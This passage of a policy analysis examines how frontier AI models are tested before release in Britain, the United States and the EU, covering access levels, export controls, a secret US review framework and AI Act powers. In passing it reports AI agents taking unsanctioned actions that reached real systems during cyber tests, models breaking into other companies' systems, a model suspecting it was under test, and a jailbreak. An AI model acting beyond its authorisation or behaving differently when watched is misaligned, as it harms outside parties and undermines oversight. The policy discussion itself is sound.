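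The date of the request is not public either. If the request came before 1 September, Anthropic was probably following it when it left AISI out, but if it came later, Anthropic may have made the choice alone. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as a second model that Anthropic had declined to submit within a month, but relied on the same Politico report, and neither company answered Kelly's questions.

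The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is consistent with AISI's earlier access to Mythos and Fable if American testers had gone first. But testing second may leave AISI no time before release. If a developer plans 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it, a 25-day US review leaves AISI five days. If the review takes all 30, AISI can test before release only if the company postpones the launch.

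### What access consists of

Access can mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Specialists sort it into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, though they draw the boundaries in different places. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt a shared set of these terms. The table shows a common way to divide them and the main danger of each.

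| Access | What testers can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the replies, as a customer does | Someone steals a tester's login and uses an unreleased model |
| Grey-box | Also see part of the inside, such as the model's reasoning or the design of its safeguards | Someone learns how to get past the safeguards |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the weights | Someone copies the weights, and nobody can recall the copy |

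Testers also need to know which version of a model they have. Developers add safeguards to a released model, such as filters that block requests for help with hacking. Suppose a model without its filters completes a hacking task in 40% of attempts, and the filters stop 95% of attempts. Testers who have only the filtered version will see it succeed 2% of the time and may conclude that it is bad at hacking, but a criminal who gets around the filters will have a model that succeeds 40% of the time. Testers who have only the unfiltered version will learn what the model can do, but not whether the filters work. Testers therefore need both versions, with the filters that the company will actually use.

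That last condition was in dispute at the July hearing. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company can adjust its safeguards until the day of release, so a tester's findings on an earlier version may not hold for the one customers get.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers who can read this text can sometimes tell why a model did something. AISI probably could not have counted the cases in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test if it had seen only the model's final answers. Internal information also helps. If a developer tells testers which of its own tests went badly, they can start there instead of rediscovering the problem.

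Time limits how much of this testers can use. Maynard also said that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. The disagreement may be about what counts as an evaluation. In the earlier example of a capability that appears once in every 100 attempts, 300 attempts gave testers a 95% chance of seeing it. If 200 tasks need 300 attempts each, every attempt takes six hours, and the developer's servers can run 500 at once, the full set takes 30 days. In five days, testers can make only 50 attempts at each task, and their chance of seeing the capability in any one task falls to about 40%. More money would not help unless the developer also provided more server capacity.

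### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Every outside organisation that can reach an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it. If each organisation has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among ten is nearly 10%. RUSI (2026) sets out these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix and examines how an adversary could exploit a tester's access.

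Testers can cause harm even when no theft occurs. In late July, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took unauthorised actions, some of which reached real people and systems. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. The incident strengthens the case for granting deep access only to testers with secure facilities. AISI has since reported extensive work on its containment and monitoring.

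Testers can also work on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave the company. But the developer can then watch the tests and might train its next model to pass them. RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. One way to follow that advice is to tie each kind of access to a security standard that testers can meet, so that a developer can refuse access only for a specific failing and not for a general worry about leaks.

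### The bargain between tester and developer

A developer with no legal duty to grant access will do so when it expects to gain more than it loses. Testers may find a weakness before criminals do, and the developer gains credibility because it can tell customers and governments that outsiders have examined its model. But testing could also cause delays or leaks, and bad findings could damage the developer's reputation.

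The tester decides how much to publish, and that affects both sides of the sum. Let s be the value of the security help and d the cost of delay and leaks. Let b be the expected cost to the developer if the tester publishes every bad finding, and c the credibility that the developer gains from a tester who does so. A tester who publishes only a share x of the bad findings costs the developer xb. But it also provides less credibility, xc, because an endorsement means little if the tester never publishes anything unwelcome. The developer grants access when:

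s + xc ≥ d + xb

Suppose s is $20 million, d is $10 million, b is $40 million and c is $20 million. If the tester publishes everything, the developer gains $40 million and loses $50 million, so it refuses access. If the tester publishes half, gains and losses are both $30 million, and the developer is just willing to grant access. A tester that wanted to keep its access would therefore have to hold back half its bad findings. It could do this without lying, by describing a trend across the industry without naming the model, choosing a milder word, or running fewer of the tests likely to embarrass the company. Outsiders would find any of these hard to detect.

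The developer would accept a tester who published everything if customers cared more about independent testing, so that c rose to $30 million, or if b fell from $40 million to $30 million. A tester could lower b that much by reporting weaknesses privately and publishing them only after the developer had repaired them, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. This works less well for a finding that a model deceives its operators, because the developer may have no quick repair.

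These numbers are invented, and real developers also weigh things the formula leaves out, including their staff's concern about safety, the chance that refusing will provoke legislation, and the wishes of their own government. If Anthropic or OpenAI expected to lose $500 million by defying the White House, AISI could not have offered enough to keep its access, even by promising to publish nothing.

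### Did AISI soften its findings?

The institute published unwelcome results in the summer of 2026. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs it conducted between 25 and 28 July, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI identified no resulting harm. The 8% of runs affected should not be read as a rate for ordinary use, because the tests were run with the cyber filters off and customers do not normally get the models that way.

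Five weeks after those tests ended, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. The evidence points toward the White House as the reason, except for the timing, which fits the theory that developers punish testers for bad news. Anthropic limited the model to American organisations, so AISI was not the only foreign body left out. The reported request also covered OpenAI, whose model accounted for only two of the 19 actions. Anthropic then carried out its own analysis of the incident, which would be unlikely if it were trying to bury the story. Retaliation can't be ruled out without the company's internal messages, but it isn't needed to explain what happened.

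The institute does not appear to have become more cautious after losing access. On 23 October, 11 days after Narayan announced that testing would continue, it returned to the subject in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. In December, the institute warned in another publication that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. A tester trying to keep developers happy could easily have found reasons to delay either publication.

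This is encouraging evidence, but the July report is a weaker test than it looks. The incident was partly AISI's own failure to contain the agents, and it affected outsiders who could have complained in public. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a hidden finding was likely to come out anyway, so there was little to gain from silence. A harder test would be whether AISI publishes a serious finding about an unreleased model against the developer's wishes. The public would not know if AISI had ever withheld such a finding.

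Parliament could check by comparing, in confidence, what the institute sends to developers with what it publishes. That would need the institute's cooperation, which was slow to come in 2026. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the MPs would be unavailable. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". De Zoete had taken over only in August and the institute was still dealing with its incident, so the delay may reflect an overloaded office. Even so, the committee can't judge whether the institute is independent if it can't get a meeting.

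### Whether the law should require access

The government has moved away from its earlier promise of binding rules without formally giving it up. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, put it to Narayan that Britain does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. He defended testing before release and enforcing existing laws afterwards, according to the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In April he wrote, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that Britain prefers to regulate the great majority of AI systems where people use them. At the July hearing he did not rule out legislation on access, but said any change should be judged by whether it preserved the result Britain already had.

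In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 November, Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Two of them are the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their release. The MPs warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

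If developers had a legal duty to give AISI access, they could no longer end the testing because they disliked the results, so AISI could publish all of its findings without losing access. The duty would also cover companies that have never volunteered for testing. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go further and turn AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes that change, arguing that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. Engineers may tell an adviser about a problem they would hide from someone who could fine their employer. The think tank also supports a narrow bill on frontier AI. The two aims are compatible because Parliament could require developers to provide access and have a different body enforce that duty, leaving AISI to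 run the tests. Companies might still become more guarded if they knew the enforcer would read AISI's reports.

A legal duty to provide access could also make that access shallower. Developers now give AISI things that a statute might not list, such as versions of their models without filters. Once a law defines what they must provide, their lawyers may advise them to provide only that. As eWeek points out, a requirement would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or an agent with tools, credentials and a network connection. AISI found the 19 unsanctioned actions by testing agents, and access limited to a model answering questions would not have revealed them. The Tony Blair Institute proposes keeping the bill flexible and delegating technical decisions, which would let officials update the definitions without a new act. It would also give companies more decisions to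 lobby over, in a setting that few voters follow.

Narayan's strongest argument is about jurisdiction. He told MPs that none of the three companies is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. That is less true in practice of Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Britain's main leverage over the others is its market. If a developer earned $1 billion a year from British customers and a new model would raise that by a fifth, delaying the British launch by a month would cost it about $17 million. A company might accept that cost to avoid a quarrel with its own government, and British customers would then get new models later than everyone else.

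September's events show how far such a law would have reached. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to models released in Britain would not have covered it. Britain could have extended the duty to every model a company trained anywhere, but would have struggled to enforce it against a company following Washington's wishes. Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models make a stronger case for legislation. If the White House had insisted on going first, a British duty would have forced the companies to choose between testing by AISI and launching in Britain on the same day as elsewhere. American officials would have had to consider that disadvantage to American companies.

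Britain would have more leverage if it acted with other countries. The European Union, a much larger market, has written access powers into law. The Commons committee has also called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A treaty that included the United States could settle who tests first and how many days each tester gets, but it would need the agreement of the US government, which asked for the delay in September.

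## The US testing centre and its unpublished framework

The White House wanted American officials to test new models before AISI did, but the American testing centre, CAISI, has no more legal power over developers than its British counterpart. CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress funds it but has never passed a law establishing it, so an administration can rename it or change its job without a vote.

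CAISI gets models to test through agreements with their developers. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI therefore did not break the agreements when it stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

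### Leadership, publication and the White House

CAISI had no permanent head after one director was dismissed in April and Chris Fall resigned in July. Fall's departure was confirmed on 20 July, 12 days before the deadline for a new federal framework for testing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director.

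ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The story contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data. Car buyers can use those results, as can engineers who think the agency made a mistake. The DualChem test that Scale AI released with CAISI shows outsiders how officials might measure a model, but not how any model scored.

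The administration also gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". At about the same time, CAISI's staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously.

CAISI has a small budget and a minor part in the new framework, so it may need a powerful patron. Supporters of the change argue that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

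Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. An informal reporting line would make such interference hard to detect, because a White House adviser could order CAISI to drop a finding by telephone and there might be no document. Presidential advisers also often refuse to testify, whereas a congressional committee could call the Commerce Secretary to testify about such an order.

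Nobody has produced evidence that a finding was altered. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings from before and after the change. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by publishing its results again, without giving up the prominence or money that supporters hope for.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order behind the new framework on 2 June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic's development of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, prompted it. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

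1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
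4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director is one of several officials whom the three lead agencies had to consult.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If the government takes all 30 and the partners then have the model to themselves for two weeks, the public gets it 44 days after the government does. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so under the order's text, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would fall outside the process if it were poor at hacking.

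Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, which means a company that officials treat unfairly cannot sue on the basis of the order.

The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the criteria were narrow or if reviews were too short to find the risks. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become targets for attackers.

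Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have gone further, because a permit system would need an existing statute or a new one, and the order invoked neither. It said courts would immediately block any attempt to run such a system without a plausible statutory basis. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used an existing statute against Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

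Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its strongest technology for general use, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the directive covered foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees, so it had to disable both models for every customer. It added that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

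Commerce relied on export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter.

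It is unsettled whether these rules cover chatbots. An essay in Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply. If it does not, the department could still stop Anthropic from sending the model's weights abroad, but would have much less power over ordinary foreign customers.

On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives challenged the process in a letter asking, among other things, whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice steps that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, later told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and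 that none was necessary.

Judges could do little to settle that disagreement, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the judicial review that applies to most agency action. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act or violated the Constitution. The procedural duties that courts usually enforce against agencies would be of little help.

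The controls lasted 18 days. By 27 June, the government had cleared about 100 American companies and their foreign employees to use Mythos, according to the LessWrong post *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access*. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic restored access the next day.

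The company had by then blocked a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and had warned that the fix would also block some harmless requests. Recorded Future's *The Shift* infers that this satisfied the White House, but finds it still unclear why the government imposed the controls. Other developers could therefore learn little from the episode about how to avoid a similar letter.

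### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. It also told the government which organisations were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working toward general availability as fast as it could.

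About 20 organisations had White House approval to use the model, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was working with the government on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch.

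No export-control letter applied to GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request.

### A framework that only participants can read

The framework was supposed to replace this improvisation with a regular process. On 3 August, a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official also did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). White House staff went through the framework with AI companies the next day. Only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

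People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term, and the precise threshold may be in the NSA's classified tests. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible.

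Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, so a review before release is the government's only chance to find a danger in time. The administration has not explained the decision, but the reason may be legal or commercial, since delaying open models would draw objections about free speech and about helping foreign competitors.

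Small developers have a different complaint. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company outside the meetings has to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms it does not know. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Stigler's theory gives a reason to take the warning seriously, because early access to a strong model is valuable and an industry's largest firms benefit if officials distribute it through a process their rivals cannot see. That would give large developers a reason to accept the secrecy, though it does not show that any of them asked for it.

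The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on 1 September. The government quickly produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) qualified the headline of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* with the words "very partly". Allen (2026), writing for the nonprofit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the administration set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind".

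The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the documents it had found, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. It did have to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

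| Record | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | 24 May 2026 | Privilege |
| 28 emails and letters naming partners cleared for early access, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

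The list's description of the 28 messages shows that officials were telling AI companies which organisations they had cleared to use a covered model. The officials took the names from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the government began approving partners before it had finished writing the rules.

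Protect Democracy had asked for documents that identify the legal authority for the framework. The government answered with the second record, a draft of the order that includes discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about authorities. The final order disclaims any power to license models. If the government has a fuller legal justification for approving partners, it did not list one.

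Some secrecy is reasonable, because if officials published their hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and criminals could learn which attacks worked. But publishing the rules for choosing a trusted partner, the length of a typical review and the procedure when a company disagrees with the result would not reveal the tests. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from secret material, and the government maintains that none of the 60 pages qualifies. No court had ruled on that by early November. Privilege seems a weaker argument for withholding the finished framework than the draft order, because American courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they apply.

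### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The legal publication Lawfare published the piece in October, after a longer version appeared on the think tank's site in August. Conner points out that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when a company may release it to the public. No single step creates a licensing regime, Conner writes, but together they amount to one. Conner also treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

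Critics on the right agreed. As early as 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The free-market Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody outside the process would learn how officials reached their conclusions.

A licence normally involves a legal ban on doing something without permission, an authority that grants or refuses permission, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The government's three interventions meet this description to different degrees.

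| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | The framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Export-control letter | Request to the company | Voluntary arrangement |
| Legal ban without permission | Yes, on access by foreigners | No | No |
| Who got access first | About 100 American companies, for Mythos | About 20 organisations | Trusted partners, unnamed |
| Published criteria | None | None | None |
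| How long it held up general release | 18 days | 12 days | Up to 30 days, plus the partners' period |

The action against Anthropic was literally licensing, since the letter stated that the company needed a licence. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify, because only the possible consequences of refusing could have made OpenAI comply.

The June events allow a rough estimate of how large that threat had to be. Suppose a day of withdrawal costs a developer three times as much as a day of delay, because customers who already rely on the model have to stop using it. An 18-day withdrawal then costs as much as 54 days of delay, so accepting a 12-day delay is cheaper if a refusal has more than a 22% chance (12 ÷ 54) of bringing an export-control letter. If the two kinds of day cost the same, the chance has to exceed 67%. The multiple of three is invented, but the calculation shows why one forceful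 act can make later requests effective. Those requests would be weaker if a court ruled that a model's reply is not an export, because a letter would be much less likely. Under such a ruling, OpenAI might have refused.

Developers may also have cooperated for other reasons. Some of their staff worry about hacking too, and a company that shares a model with federal agencies may win business from them. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it. No developer is publicly known to have released a covered model without a review. If one did and nothing happened to it, that would be convincing evidence that the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in name.

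Another dispute is whether the government singled out Anthropic, which had been fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball could not tell whether the June letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the limits on GPT-5.6 showed the policy covered the whole industry. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. The difference may reflect hostility to Anthropic, or only that Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

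Calling the system "licensing" may be too generous. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, apply, get a written decision and appeal against a refusal, but an organisation that wanted early access to GPT-5.6 could do none of these. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a White House that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the order would prevent it or require anyone to disclose it.

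The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, worries about what the government might ask for in return for approving a model. Officials can extract concessions from a company that cannot earn revenue from a new model until they approve it, whereas most theories of capture describe an industry that wins over its regulator. The first concessions may well serve the public, but later ones could restrict the content a model is allowed to produce.

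### Oversight that relies on complaints

Fire-alarm oversight works only if people know what an agency has done and have some way to challenge it. It worked fairly well for the June export controls, although the letter itself was secret. Customers lost a product overnight, so Anthropic had to explain why. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, House members sent their questions two days later, and Kessler had to answer for the decision at a hearing in July.

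People are much less likely to complain about the voluntary framework. A developer that disagrees with a review has a reason to keep quiet, because the same officials will handle its next model. A hospital left off a list of trusted partners may never learn that the list existed, and rival developers cannot read the terms. Coercion therefore drew more scrutiny than cooperation, and an administration that wants to avoid hearings has a reason to prefer requests to orders.

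Secrecy makes lenient reviews even harder to detect than unfair ones. If reviewers missed a dangerous ability, or noticed it and let the model through, neither the developer nor the trusted partners would have much reason to disclose it. Outside researchers could have noticed such failures by comparing the findings in CAISI's reports with their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a broader shift of the same kind, in which decisions about who may use advanced models move from open politics to national security.

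The order also leaves a gap around accidents at AI companies. It covers models that are nearly ready for release and does not require developers to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and Nolan reports that in early August Meta became the third major developer to do so. At the White House meeting that week, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent accidents during a developer's earlier tests.

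In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants a law that requires companies to report incidents and allows serious ones to be investigated. A federal law would need to define incidents more broadly than California's SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The definition would need to cover a model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it does little harm.

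### Proposals for reform

On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the present amount. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needs. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September and, like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire on 3 January unless both chambers pass it.

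A founding statute would make CAISI harder for a president to abolish or reshape, and would give Congress a clearer claim to its reports. It would not by itself oblige developers to hand over models, and the NSA would still decide which models the framework covers.

OpenAI has proposed a stronger role for CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would also write California's, New York's and Illinois's safety laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. How well this served the public would depend on CAISI's performance, because states could no longer act if federal testing were weak.

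The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Security-cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

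These research centres take no money from the developers they would assess, they already have secure facilities, and their staff know the agencies. But their ties to the agencies are also a weakness. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which funds most of the centres on the federation's list, and one of them, a unit of the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA. The centres would therefore not be independent of the officials whose work they were checking, and their findings would probably stay classified. Publishing the criteria, as proposed, would help outsiders more, because an excluded company could then show that it met them.

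Other proposals would have Congress limit the executive. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends a statute that sets standards and defines each agency's role. It concedes that a future administration could still act differently, but companies could then point to a clear standard and courts could enforce it. The Center for American Progress would give the president an explicit power to temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. That would legalise some of what happened in June in exchange for disclosure.

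Congress does not need a new law to read the existing framework. FOIA's exemptions apply to requests from the public and do not let agencies withhold records from Congress. Several senators had already asked the administration for information about the framework by August, but the minority party cannot issue subpoenas on its own. Once Democrats chair the committees in January, they could demand the seven pages and the lists of trusted partners, although members could not publicly disclose anything classified.

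## The European Union's legal powers over AI developers

The European Union can legally require most of what AISI and CAISI have to ask for. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. It can also test the model, order the company to withdraw it, and fine the company for refusing to cooperate. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. The EU is therefore the best available test of whether legal powers free a regulator from depending on the companies it regulates.

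### Duties and powers in the AI Act

The companies' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

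The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The table is based on the text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | It must state the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
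| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | The information from the provider is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the provider has had a chance to respond |

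The fines also apply to a company that ignores a request, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. The two ceilings are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million, several hundred times the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

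The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what access means in practice. Access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. Speed and capacity matter because, in the earlier example of AISI's tests, five days on the developer's servers allowed only 50 attempts at each task. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests.

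The same regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before opening any formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can stop a company from putting a model on the market. Otherwise, companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers did. It postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose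 provider also built the underlying model (ChatGPT is an example), according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the system in these cases.

### How the Code of Practice came about

Articles 53 and 55 do not explain how thorough a risk assessment has to be. The Act left that to a voluntary Code of Practice, and so added another chain of delegation:

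EU legislators → Commission → independent experts → providers

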